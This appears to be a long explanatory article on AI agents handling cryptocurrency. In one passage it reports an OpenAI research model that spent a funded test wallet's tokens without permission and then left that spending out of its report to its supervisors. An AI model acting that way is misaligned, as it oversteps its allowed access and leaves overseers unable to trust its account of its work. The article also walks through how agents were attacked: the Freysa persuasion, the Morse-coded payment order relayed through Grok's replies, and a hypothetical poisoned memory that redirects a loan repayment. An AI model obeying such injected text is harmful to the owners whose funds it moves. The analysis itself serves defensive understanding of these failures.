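With Ghosh's tolerance of 1 percent, if a simulated sale of 1.5 ETH brings in 2,400 USDC, the real one must bring in at least 2,376. The account also checks how much the recipient of a payment receives, because some tokens deduct a fee on every transfer. In ten of the attacks, the token's owner raised that fee after the simulation. The wallet sent exactly the simulated amount, but only 10 to 70 percent of it would have arrived.

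With these conditions, 40 of the 50 transactions reverted, and the other ten went through without profit for the attacker. The conditions added about 41,000 gas per transaction, or about $1 at 10 gwei with ETH at $2,500. ChainClaw runs all its checks before signing, so it has no equivalent protection.

### Following a transaction after sending it

ChainClaw's runtime layer keeps the private key in a separate vault, which signs only for authorised components. After a transaction is broadcast, a monitor polls the node for its status. Once a block includes the transaction, the monitor counts later blocks up to a safety threshold, then marks the transaction as confirmed. If the transaction reverts or the time limit passes, the monitor marks it as failed and passes the result back.

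Treating a timeout as a failure risks a double payment, because a transaction with a low fee can sit in the public pool and execute later. AgentLibOS labels this situation "unknown", which is safer.

Counting blocks is also a crude test on Ethereum. TheRPC, a provider of access to nodes, recommends reading the network's own "safe" and "finalized" markers. It says "safe" is usually enough, but advises waiting for "finalized", which takes about 12.8 minutes, for anything irreversible. A loan agent could make its next decision when a repayment is marked "safe" and save the repayment to long-term memory when it is marked "finalized".

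The layers share a memory that keeps previews, guard decisions and transaction results across restarts. It retrieves past records by similarity and periodically summarises old ones. The consistency module depends on these records to detect conflicts, and because the memory is shared, a false record could cause errors in several layers at once. Wei and colleagues did not test attacks on the memory.

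### What the experiments measured

Wei and colleagues compared ChainClaw with OpenClaw, LangChain (a popular toolkit for building agents) and ReAct (a simple method that alternates reasoning with actions). All four used the same language model, moonshot-v1-8k. ChainClaw scored a perfect 1.00 on every measure in all seven tasks. The others scored as follows, where correctness is how closely the answer or transaction matched the right one, and safety is the share of illegal operations blocked:

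| Task | Correctness: ReAct | LangChain | OpenClaw | Safety: ReAct | LangChain | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read an ETH balance | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | – | – | – |
| Read a token permission | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | – | – | – |
| Transfer 10 USDC | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Approve spending of 100 USDC | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Approve, then swap | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
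| Refuse to drain the wallet | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| React to an on-chain event | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

OpenClaw often carried out tasks incorrectly. In the USDC transfer, for example, it completed 86 percent of the steps but scored only 0.25 for correctness.

The researchers also removed parts of ChainClaw one at a time. Without the action guard, safety on the draining task fell from 1.00 to 0.00. It was 0.60 with only the guard's fixed rules and 0.65 without simulation. Most of the safety gain thus came from the intelligence layer, particularly the guard. Removing the event component cut completion of the event task to 0.17 and left the other tasks unchanged. Without live blockchain data, correctness on the balance task fell to 0.33.

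The agents read real balances on Ethereum, but every task that would have changed something stopped at the preview. Nothing was broadcast, so no assets were at stake, and the benchmark could not test whether ChainClaw copes with changes between simulation and execution. Removing the transaction monitor lowered the robustness score for the swap from 1.00 to 0.45, which is hard to interpret because there was no live transaction to monitor.

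Other figures are odd too. The paper defines efficiency as

efficiency = 1 − (resources used ÷ resources allowed)

so ChainClaw's score of 1.00 would mean that it used no gas, steps or time at all. It gives no delays in seconds or costs in dollars, and doesn't say how many times each task ran. ChainClaw without its event component completed much less of the event task than OpenClaw, which never had that component and scored 0.67.

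Wei and colleagues conclude that reliable agents on blockchains need a dedicated architecture "rather than a stronger model". They tested only one model, an old one with a context window of about 8,000 tokens, so they can't know how much a stronger model would have helped the baselines. In Ghosh's small trial, a strong model resisted most of the prompt injections without a guard.

In a user study, 12 people compared ChainClaw with an OpenClaw-style system in three scenarios. They rated ChainClaw's safety at 6.31 out of 7, compared with 4.18 for the other system, and preferred ChainClaw 72 percent of the time. The results are decent evidence that people like explanations and previews, but their confidence could be misplaced if the real outcome differs from the preview.

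### The loan as the price falls

Suppose the oracle's price for ETH drops to $1,600, which takes the loan's health factor to 1.07. ChainClaw's orchestration layer would rank this as urgent and plan to approve 2,400 USDC, then use it to repay part of the loan. The consistency module would check that the wallet has the money. The simulation should show the debt falling to $9,600 and the health factor rising to 1.33. The guard would check that the approval covers only 2,400 USDC and names Aave's real contract. After the broadcast, the monitor would wait for the receipt. If the transaction reverted, ChainClaw would make a new plan at the new price.

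The preview could delay urgent transactions. Wei and colleagues describe the user authorising a transaction after reading the preview, so if the price of the collateral falls at night, the loan may be liquidated before the user wakes. To avoid this, the operator would have to authorise loan repayments in advance.

A repayment is less exposed to price changes than a swap, because the amount repaid stays the same. If ETH falls to $1,520 before the transaction runs, the health factor ends up at 1.27 instead of 1.33, which is still fairly safe. But if ETH falls to $1,490, a liquidator could repay half the debt before the agent's transaction runs, as in the earlier example. The borrower would then owe $6,000 against $8,600 of collateral, and repaying $840 would restore the target, but the agent's pending transaction would still spend $2,400. This can happen without anyone attacking the agent,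 and even if its simulation was accurate when it ran.

Ghosh's guard would probably block even an ordinary repayment, because the wallet sends USDC and gets no token in return. The owner would need to add a rule that counts the reduction in debt as value received.

None of ChainClaw's seven tasks involves a loan. *From Risk to Rescue* (2026), which proposes an agent for preventing liquidations, has a more suitable test for loans. It replays the histories of real Aave users in a simulator that adds interest at every step and applies the same market prices to everyone. It also checks whether each user's wallet held enough money for the proposed action, such as repaying a loan.

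### Valid transactions that serve the wrong person

Simulating a transaction shows what it will do, but somebody still has to decide whether the owner wants that result, because a transfer of 2,400 USDC to a thief can also run without errors in a simulation.

An attack on the loan repayment would be harder to detect. Aave's repay function takes the borrower's address as an argument, so anyone can repay anyone's loan. If a false memory replaced the owner's address with an attacker's, the simulation would show the expected amount going to Aave's genuine contract and a debt falling by $2,400, but the debt would be the attacker's. The health factor of the owner's loan would still be 1.07 in the simulation. A runtime could catch the attack by checking this, but only if a developer had included that check and stored the owner's address somewhere the attacker couldn't change.

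ChainClaw's guard uses a language model to compare the action with the user's intent. This could catch a transfer that plainly contradicts the request. It would help less if the planner and the guard both relied on the same false record, because the action would match the intent inferred from that record.

Fake services are even harder to detect. A bridge moves assets between blockchains, so deposits to real and fake bridges look alike at first because assets leave the wallet and nothing comes back on the same blockchain. In Ghosh's tests, the language model reviewer approved every deposit to a fake bridge, with or without a simulation. Ghosh's guard refused them all, but it would refuse deposits to a real bridge for the same reason. To use a bridge, an owner has to add it to a list of permitted destinations, and the guard then depends on that list being correct.

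## Freysa, AIXBT and Lobstar Wilde: three ways agents lost funds

The tests of ChainClaw and of Ghosh's guard put no real money at risk, but agents in actual use have lost real assets, for different reasons. In November 2024 a contestant persuaded the agent Freysa to pay out its prize fund. In March 2025 AIXBT lost ether to an intruder who had apparently got into its operator's control panel. In February 2026 Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger its whole holding of a token after a restart left a gap in its records.

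### Freysa: persuading the model

Freysa was a game in which anyone could pay a fee to send an agent a message arguing for the prize fund. It opened on 22 November 2024 with one instruction to the agent, never to transfer money, according to the news site Bitcoinist. A sender whose message worked won the whole fund. Otherwise, 70 percent of the fee went into the fund. The fee rose as the game went on.

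The Freysa challenge lasted less than a week. The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024) reports 482 attempts by 195 players. The winner, p0pular.eth, received 13.19 ETH. A later article in The Block, *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'*, puts the prize at $47,316.05 and the final fee at $449.22.

The model had a function for releasing the prize. The winner convinced it that the function was for accepting incoming money, and then offered a donation. The model called the function to accept the donation, and the code paid out the fund. The instruction never to transfer money was still in the prompt, but the model didn't recognize the call as a transfer.

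Players could prepare carefully, because the prompt and source code were open to everyone, as the software developer Simon Willison, in *0xfreysa/agent*, pointed out. They also had many tries, and only one had to work. If each attempt independently has a chance q of succeeding, then

chance that the fund survives n attempts = (1 − q)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.2 percent chance of succeeding, the fund has a 38 percent chance of surviving 482 attempts, which rises to 91 percent if each attempt has a 0.02 percent chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since players can learn from failures, so the fund's true odds were probably worse. The rising fee was a weak deterrent because the prize rose with it. By the end, a message was worth buying for anyone who thought it had a 1 percent chance of winning. Ordinary agents on social media lack even this deterrent, because attackers can message them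 for free.

Code outside the model could have caught the mistake, because the transaction would empty the fund however the model interpreted it. But the game depended on the model being the only barrier, so nobody could stop the payout. There was also nothing to recover, since the winner had taken the money within the rules. Freysa is therefore good evidence that a determined crowd could talk a 2024 model out of its instructions, but we can't infer much from it about agents whose operators want to keep their money.

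A later contest put a separate authorisation layer between the model and the money. *APort Vault* (2026) describes a payment agent that people tried to trick into paying a recipient its policy didn't allow. They made 4,371 usable attempts, 853 of them at the hardest level, and nobody claimed that level's $5,000 prize. The prize was about a tenth of Freysa's, so it may have attracted less effort.

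### AIXBT: using the operator's controls

AIXBT posts commentary on cryptocurrency markets. On 18 March 2025 it sent an attacker about 55 ETH, then worth some $100,000, according to The Block's *AI crypto bot AIXBT lost $100,000 worth of ETH* (2025). The money came from its "simulation wallet", which held real ether despite its name. AIXBT used the wallet to build model portfolios.

Reports of the cause differ somewhat. 0rxbt, who runs the account, called it a "dashboard access hack" and denied that anyone had manipulated the agent. The Block also reported that two "malicious replies" had prompted the transfer, and suggested that the attacker had manipulated the agent through social media posts. The two explanations could both be true if the intruder entered the replies through the dashboard. No detailed technical breakdown was available at the time, so the main evidence for an access failure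 is the operator's statement. The team's response is consistent with that statement, because they paused the dashboard, changed servers and moved to new keys. These steps address a break-in but would do little to stop someone from manipulating the model with messages.

If 0rxbt is right, a better model would probably not have prevented the loss. An order sent through the operator's own panel looks like the operator's order, and an agent that follows it is working as designed. A fixed script connected to the same panel would also have sent the money. Labelling each instruction with its source worked well against planted memories, but it would have made things worse here, because the order would have been labelled "operator". Freysa's model, by contrast, should have refused because the person asking had no authority over the fund.

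The protection has to come before or after the model. The operator can require a second proof of identity to open the panel, or require someone to approve large transfers through a channel that the panel doesn't control.

Anyone watching the wallet could have seen the ether leave, but only the operator could have seen an unfamiliar login beforehand. The theft was in the news the same day, soon enough to protect the remaining systems but too late to save the 55 ETH. The Block reported no recovery. AIXBT's token fell more than 21 percent that day, so people who had never entrusted anything to the wallet also lost money.

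### Lobstar Wilde: a gap in the records

Lobstar Wilde ran on OpenClaw, the runtime that ChainClaw extends. Its developer, Nik Pash, gave it a wallet with $50,000, an account on X and access to trading services. According to his post *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* (2026), on the blog pashpashpash, a stranger then created LOBSTAR, a token named after the agent, and gave the agent 5 percent of the supply. The agent began buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token at a time and sending it to people who begged for money on X.

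One morning Pash found that the agent had done nothing for more than six hours. A tool name in its conversation had exceeded a limit of 200 characters, and the model's provider rejected every request that included it. OpenClaw normally has the model save important facts to files before it summarises a long conversation, but the session crashed before it was long enough to trigger that step. Starting a summary manually also failed, because it required a call to the same model. Pash had to start a new, empty session and told the agent to catch up by reading its old ones.

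| Information | Where it was | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Personality, tools and long-term notes | Files on disk | Loaded automatically |
| The practice of buying tokens and giving them away | Old conversation | Rebuilt from transcripts |
| The gift of 5 percent of the supply | Old conversation | Not rebuilt |
| Present balance | Blockchain | Read correctly, then misinterpreted |

Soon afterwards a user asked for 4 SOL (Solana's currency), about $320, supposedly for an uncle's medical treatment. The agent bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR and then checked its balance, which was 52 million tokens. It treated the whole balance as the amount it had just bought and sent all of it. Pash valued the tokens at roughly $450,000.

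The restart therefore restored the agent's habits without the one fact that had made them safe. If the agent had lost all its memory, it might have asked what it was supposed to do. Instead, it resumed spending within minutes, and Pash could not tell it apart from the agent that had crashed.

The missing check is a subtraction:

tokens bought = balance after the purchase − balance before it

At the price implied by Pash's figures, $300 would buy about 35,000 tokens, so the agent sent about 1,500 times too many. It could have caught the mistake without its old memories by reading the balance again before buying, or by looking up the amount in the record of the purchase. Either check would have worked after any kind of crash, so both are better protection than a more reliable memory.

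Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) note in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that a payment cap would also have stopped the transfer without anyone having to work out why the agent made it. But the cap would have had to cover LOBSTAR as well as SOL. A list of approved recipients would have suited this agent badly because it routinely paid strangers.

According to the news site ForkLog, a user on X suggested instead that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread the number's format. That would be an error of exactly a thousandfold, a common kind of software mistake, but the inflated figure would have had to match the agent's entire balance by coincidence. Pash's account is more likely because it explains the match, though he also had the largest stake in how the loss was explained. The on-chain record can't show which account is right.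 Edge & Node, a blockchain software company, raised the possibility that the incident was a marketing stunt. The token rose by more than 30 percent as the story spread.

The loss was also smaller than the headline figure in one sense, because the latest price is a poor guide to what a large holding could sell for. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) valued the tokens at $441,788, but the recipient sold part of them for about $40,000. According to Edge & Node, buyers then ran out.

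The first sign of trouble was the agent's silence, which Pash could have noticed up to six hours earlier than he did. He then supervised the restart and noticed nothing wrong, because the agent behaved as usual. He learned of the transfer when people tagged him online, and by then it was final. He does not report getting any tokens back. But the publicity increased trading in LOBSTAR, and the agent's wallet received a fee on each trade. By his account, the wallet held more than $300,000 by the end of the day. Within hours, the agent was paying people $500 each to complete odd tasks.

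A restart can also cut an agent off from its funds. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports a bug in Fetch.ai's agent software. On first use, the software generates two random private keys, gives one to the running agent and saves the other. After a restart, the agent loads the saved key and has a different address. Nobody can then reach money sent to the first address, because the software never saved its key. The researchers confirmed the bug by running the code, but they don't report any losses from it.

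### Grok's wallet

A theft in May 2026 involved both a model that was persuaded and a failure of access control. Bankr, a service that trades cryptocurrency on command, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and one of these accounts belonged to Grok, xAI's chatbot. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, nobody at xAI administered Grok's wallet, and any post from Grok's account could control it.

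The attacker first sent the wallet a Bankr membership token, which raised its permissions. A wallet's owner can't normally refuse an incoming token, so a stranger could change what the wallet was allowed to do. The attacker then had Grok decode a Morse code message containing a payment instruction. Decoding Morse code is harmless in itself, but Bankr's bot treated Grok's public replies as orders from the wallet's owner, so it made the payment.

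The bot sent three billion DRB tokens. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts their value at $150,000 to $200,000. Live Bitcoin News' *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet* gives about $174,000 at the time of the transfer, citing the on-chain record. The attacker sold the tokens almost immediately and closed the X account within minutes. Everything was public, including the request, but a person would have had to be watching at that moment to catch it.

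Unusually, the attacker returned most of the money, about 80 percent according to Bankr's founder, which would leave roughly $35,000 outstanding. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* noted that the recovery depended on people coordinating afterwards, not on any limit set beforehand. According to the summary site TodayOnChain, a group from the DRB community claimed that the attacker offered to return the money only after members had obtained the attacker's personal details. Bankr has since disabled actions triggered by replies on X, and now offers customers optional limits on which internet addresses and access keys can give orders.

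Victims of such losses have depended on luck or goodwill. Hua and colleagues propose that an agent's provider make a promise in advance, such as never to exceed a payment cap, and back it with money locked in a smart contract. If an independent verifier finds a breach in the agent's logs, the contract pays the user a fixed sum. In tests on three benchmarks, the system detected a breach in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained one, and in 79.8 percent when the agents kept better-structured records. The scheme wouldn't have helped Pash, because the payout would have come from his own money.

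### A payment made twice

A much smaller loss is better documented technically. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) describes an agent that bought bitcoin every day with 200 USDT, a token pegged to the dollar. On 30 April 2026 the wallet software reported that the purchase had failed, although it had gone through. The agent tried again, and three minutes later it had spent 400 USDT, though the owner did receive bitcoin for the extra 200.

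Like Lobstar Wilde, the agent acted on a wrong belief about its own finances, but the cause was a false report from its software, not lost memory. Yin's remedy treats an unclear result as uncertain, as AgentLibOS does, and also requires the agent to check the blockchain for the first payment before it sends another. Yin reports no duplicate payments in 87 runs of such agents after the change. But only 28 of those runs ended in a purchase, and in another 28 the agent handed the decision to a person. Yin withheld the transaction records for privacy, so outsiders can't check these figures.

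Together, the checks are meant to ensure that the agent either does nothing or carries out exactly the transaction it previewed, once. Lobstar Wilde's transfer would have passed if no person had reviewed the preview, because the agent meant to send 52 million tokens, had permission to make transfers, and sent the tokens once. Yin acknowledges this limit for unattended agents and suggests adding caps and approved destinations to their permissions.

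### When the agent takes someone else's funds

An agent can also take funds from someone else. On 26 June 2026, an OpenAI research model was updating a cryptocurrency trading app and needed tokens to pay fees on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model failed to get free tokens and then used a funded wallet without permission. The tokens had almost no real value.

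According to *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026), the model also left the spending out of its report on the work. A supervisor who read only that report would have had no reason to look further. The transactions were on a public ledger, and the wallet's owner could have found them by checking the balance.

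## Whether deployed trading agents act on their own

The losses of Freysa, AIXBT and Lobstar Wilde are fairly well understood because people close to the agents explained them. For most trading agents, outsiders have only the blockchain record and the project's own description. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) tried to find out how much of the trading the software does by itself and who has made money from it. Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investment firm, and Zhao works at Ava Labs, which develops the Avalanche blockchain. Both employers benefit when people invest in this industry, so the paper's unflattering numbers are more credible than its mild conclusion that the market is still immature.

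### Ten projects, three active traders

The survey started from about 1,900 crypto projects that the price-tracking site CoinGecko tagged as AI, plus 182 from a database of venture funding. Most of them sold infrastructure, such as computing power. Another 1,035 presented themselves as using AI to invest or trade on a blockchain. From these, Yu and colleagues picked ten to examine closely:

| What the project does | Projects |
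|---|---|
| Trades actively with pooled funds | ai16z/Eliza, Axelrod, Alpha Arena |
| Earns yield through deposits and staking | Axal, Giza |
| Gives advice or simulates trades | AIXBT, Numerai Crypto, Surf, TrueNorth, Truth Terminal |

ai16z/Eliza is the trading agent that first made ElizaOS popular. TrueNorth can prepare a trade, but the user has to approve it. Truth Terminal is a public agent associated with a joke token called GOAT, and it also received money from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

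Yu and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of "agents" do not trade autonomously. Their interviews support this better than their ten hand-picked projects do. The selection favoured large projects and deliberately mixed different strategies, so three in ten is not an estimate for the other thousand. In the interviews, the team behind Virtuals Protocol, a platform with over 17,000 agents by September 2025, said that most of them were basic connections to outside services and that few were advanced at executing trades. This account is more credible because the team had an incentive to make its platform sound more impressive.

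### How Virtuals builds and sells an agent

Virtuals handles more of an agent's setup than ElizaOS does. Its decision-making software, GAME, divides the work between a planner and several specialised workers. If the goal is to grow a treasury, the planner might first choose a research worker and then a trading worker. Each worker runs a sequence of functions, some of which send transactions. Developers choose which trading plugins to install, so a Virtuals agent may be unable to trade.

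Each agent also gets an NFT (a unique digital item) on the Base blockchain as its identity. The NFT comes with its own account, which the NFT's owner normally controls. The agent can use this account to hold assets and pay other agents for services. A separate protocol holds these payments in escrow.

The public can buy a token named after the agent. It starts on a bonding curve, a formula that raises the price with each purchase and lowers it with each sale. Buyers pay in VIRTUAL, the platform's own currency. As an invented example, suppose that

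price in VIRTUAL = tokens already sold ÷ 1,000

Alice buys the first 100 tokens for 5 VIRTUAL, and Bob buys the next 100 for 15. If Alice then sells, she receives 15, a profit of 10. Bob can now get only 5 for his tokens, a loss of 10. This can happen without the agent making any trades. Once a token's total value passes a threshold, the token moves to an ordinary exchange contract, where its price still depends on what the next buyer will pay.

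### What a signature proves

Four of the ten projects have public wallet addresses. Yu and colleagues could see the trades made from these wallets, but could not establish for any wallet whether software or a person had started them.

The network checks only that the signer had the private key for the sender's address, so a purchase looks the same whether a language model, a script or a member of the team chose it.

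The timing of trades is only weak evidence of whether an agent acts on its own. Trading at all hours suggests software, but that software could be a simple script. Yu and colleagues suggest that projects publish signed logs linking each decision to its trade, or use a secure enclave to prove which code ran. A signed log would still be the operator's own account of what happened, though it would be harder to change later.

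One company, DX Research Group, has published a detailed analysis of such logs. They come from DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day event it ran on Base in February and March 2026, in which 3,505 users funded vaults with real ETH. According to its *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026), users configured the vaults, but only the agents executed trades. Code outside the model enforced the maximum trade size and let users pause an agent. About every five minutes, each agent chose to buy, sell or do nothing. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, count 7.5 million calls to the model and about 300,000 on-chain actions, so roughly one call in 25 led to an on-chain action.

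This is good evidence that thousands of agents can trade real money without a person approving each transaction, although it comes from the company that ran them. It is weaker evidence that the agents act independently of each other, because all the vaults used the same model, and on 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within an hour.

In the company's later fleet, which traded on the exchange Hyperliquid, the software around the model influenced what the agents bought. Each agent saw a list of the three biggest gainers, along with some other assets. Agents could also trade unlisted assets, but they picked the third-ranked gainer 290 times and the fourth-ranked one only 160 times. Barton and colleagues estimate that appearing on the list made an asset 1.75 times as likely to be chosen. Listing four gainers instead of three would probably have changed what the agents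 bought, even with the same model and the same instructions from owners.

Owners had a similar influence through a risk slider, which they set from 1 to 5. Each step up added about 0.425 to the agent's leverage, the size of its bet relative to the money behind it. These agents did not need approval to trade, but their owners and developers had decided a lot in advance.

### Calculating who gained

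To measure profits, Yu and colleagues switched to a partly different group of projects, consisting of 11 on Solana with known treasury addresses. They left out Virtuals because its users need VIRTUAL to buy any agent's token, which makes it hard to link their VIRTUAL holdings to a particular agent. They calculated profits for the treasuries and for 925,323 wallets that had held the projects' tokens.

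The method is first-in, first-out matching, which assumes that a holder sells their oldest tokens first:

profit = sum over matched sales of quantity × (selling price − buying price) + (present value − cost) of the tokens left

Suppose somebody buys 100 tokens at $1, buys another 100 at $3, and then sells 150 at $2. The price later falls to $0.50.

| Tokens | Bought at | Sold at or now worth | Result |
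|---|---|---|---|
| First 100, sold | $1 | $2 | +$100 |
| Next 50, sold | $3 | $2 | −$50 |
| Last 50, still held | $3 | $0.50 | −$125 |
| Total | | | −$75 |

The holder has a realized gain of $50 and an unrealized loss of $125. A different matching rule would change both figures, but their total would still be −$75, because the holder paid $400, received $300 and has tokens worth $25.

The study worked from daily balances, not individual trades. It treats any increase in a wallet's tokens as a purchase at that day's price and any decrease as a sale. If somebody buys 100 tokens in the morning at $1 and sells them in the evening at $2, the balance ends the day unchanged and the method misses the $100 profit. Gifts cause a worse error because the method counts them as purchases. Somebody who receives 100 free tokens when the price is $2 and sells them at $0.50 has made $50, but the method records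 a loss of $150.

### Treasuries up, holders down

At the last snapshot, from February 2026, the treasuries were up a combined $34.3 million and the holders were down a combined $191.7 million. Results differed widely between projects. In the table, the combined results for ai16z/Eliza and Aiccelerate DAO are the average result multiplied by the number of wallets.

| Project | Treasury | Wallets | Holders combined | Median holder | Holders with a loss |
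|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ai16z/Eliza | Gain | 323,320 | About −$4.5 million | −$3.93 | 66.6% |
| Truth Terminal | Loss | 287,946 | +$24.1 million | −$0.01 | 53.8% |
| Zerebro | Gain | 222,433 | +$8.4 million | −$0.19 | 65.8% |
| Aiccelerate DAO | Gain | 9,982 | About −$166 million | −$29.69 | 78.1% |

Most of the net loss therefore comes from one project with about 1 percent of the wallets. The net loss is also a small difference between two larger sums, about $2.2 billion of gains and $2.4 billion of losses. The biggest losing wallets in ai16z, Truth Terminal and Aiccelerate DAO together lost $229 million, more than the entire net loss. If any of these wallets belonged to an insider who had received tokens for free, the net loss figure could be badly wrong.

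The finding that most holders lost money is more reliable, since a few huge wallets can't change it. About 62 percent of wallets lost money and 28 percent gained, though the typical loss was tiny. The top 1 percent of winning wallets (2,590 wallets) accounted for 81.4 percent of all gains.

The paper gives holders' gains at the peak as $3.85 billion in one place and $2.4 billion in others. Holders of ai16z alone had gained $2.45 billion at their peak, so the lower figure may cover only that project rather than all 11.

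Agent tokens fell 93 percent on average from their highest prices, while SOL fell 54 percent from its peak over the study period. Only people who bought at the peak lost that much. Nearly all the agent tokens peaked within a few weeks of each other, and a shared craze explains that timing better than a dozen agents all starting to trade badly at once.

Token prices also had little relation to the money the agents managed. Axelrod's token peaked at a total value of $22.7 million, while the agent's treasury never held more than $2,244, a ratio of about 10,000 to 1. For ai16z the ratio was 118 to 1. Most treasuries peaked after their tokens did, so buyers were not simply bidding up the tokens of agents that already held a lot of money.

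The treasuries' gains are also poor evidence of trading skill. If a project gives an agent tokens and their price rises, the method records a profit even if the agent never trades. The paper's survey of projects lists only $138,957 under ai16z's management in November 2025, so little of that treasury's gain remained by then, unless the two parts of the study counted different wallets.

Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* that none of this shows whether any agent traded competently. The study also covers only one boom and bust and leaves out agents without a public treasury. It does show that buying an agent's token is a very different investment from giving the agent money to trade. Truth Terminal's token holders gained overall while its treasury lost money, whereas Aiccelerate DAO's holders lost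 overall while its treasury gained.

The ElizaOS token and foundation came to an end in August 2026, but development of the software continued, which shows even more clearly that the token and the software are separate. Operators don't need a token to run an open-source program, and the program's survival doesn't repay the people who bought one.

### Can the models trade?

ElizaOS's developers told Yu and colleagues that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight and specialist information. The study's main period ended in November 2025, and much stronger models have come out since.

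The best-known live test from that time is Alpha Arena, which the research company Nof1 ran from mid-October to early November 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes giving leading models $10,000 each to trade on Hyperliquid with no human intervention. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Qwen3-Max finished with $12,231 and DeepSeek with $10,489, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and GPT-5 finished with between $4,126 and $5,799. The six models' combined $60,000 fell to about $42,300.

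In a second contest that November, eight models traded tokens that track American technology stocks. Each model traded under four sets of conditions, which made 32 accounts. According to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), a Chinese review of both contests, only six accounts made money, and the 32 together lost about a third of their value. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6 percent when it could see its rivals' standings. It made 158 trades in that setting, while Qwen, the previous winner, made 1,418 in one run. By late November 2026 the next season had not begun, and Nof1's founder still thought that models could not be left to manage money alone.

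Contests this short can't separate skill from luck. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested six models more carefully on US stocks in 91 simulated runs. The agents traded three historical periods and saw each headline only after its time of publication. Wang then split each run's return using

return above Treasury bills = alpha + b₁ × market + b₂ × size + b₃ × growth + b₄ × momentum + noise

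Each b measures how strongly the agent's returns followed the market or a common style of investing, such as buying recent winners. Alpha is the return that these exposures don't account for, and it might reflect skill. Suppose an agent earns 6 percent more than Treasury bills while the market earns 10 percent more. If b₁ is 0.5 and the agent has no other exposures, market exposure accounts for 5 percentage points and alpha is the remaining 1 point.

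No run had a statistically significant alpha. That is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a single run would have needed an alpha of roughly 14 percent a year to stand out from the noise. The average over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3 percent a year, with a range of uncertainty from −4.7 to 0.1. A simple rule that follows price trends also did much better than the models in two of the three periods:

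| Average return | 2026 rally | 2022 fall | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| Fund tracking the S&P 500 | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

The models lost less than the market in 2022 mainly because they kept much of their money in cash. In 2020 they had 69 percent in stocks at the market's peak and 14 percent at the bottom, and they bought back in only after much of the recovery. They also tended to choose stocks with good news, but the news score had almost no relation to the following week's returns. Removing the headlines from two of the models' inputs did not measurably change their results.

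Barton and colleagues found no edge in crypto either, although its markets are less efficient and might therefore offer more opportunities. In DX Terminal Pro, the median vault ended with 49 percent of its starting value, and only 16 percent of vaults made a profit. Each swap carried a 2.3 percent fee, so a vault that moved its whole balance into a token and back 15 times would have lost half its value even if the price had never changed.

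The Hyperliquid fleet mostly traded simulated money at live prices. In one week of August 2026, 15 percent of its active agents were in profit, compared with 53 percent of a sample of human retail traders. The agents typically used five times leverage in both calm and volatile markets, so they were far more likely to lose their whole stake when prices moved sharply.

A stronger model may not have helped much. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 situations from their fleet with three models, including Claude Fable 5. All three fell short of the best achievable result by about 2.6 percentage points, and the differences between them were well within the noise. Claude Fable 5 was more consistent on repeats of the same situation, but its replay cost about 25 times as much as that of one of the Qwen models.

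A few results look better. In a six-week live test on currencies, metals and a stock index, HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports a return of nearly 10 percent for Qwen, while GPT roughly broke even. Six weeks is too short to rule out luck. The trading system described in *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) returned 34.5 percent on paper between March and August 2026, against 14.4 percent for a fund tracking the S&P 500. However, the account ran on fixed fallback rules instead of the language models' analysis, so the gain can't be attributed to the models.

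The developers' remark has therefore held up better than one might expect, but it is still untested for the strongest models of late 2026. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports the nearest evidence, a test by the research group Andon Labs in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon ran 15 small businesses. They lost money on every one, though running a business for three days is quite different from trading.

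### Can they follow trading rules?

An agent without any trading skill could still be useful if it reliably carried out its owner's strategy. Wang added one rule to GPT-5.6 Luna's instructions, to keep 30 percent of the account in cash when the market looked uncertain or risky. The share of the account in stocks fell by 30 percentage points on average, and fell in all six comparisons. The account's largest drop in value was 9.4 percentage points smaller.

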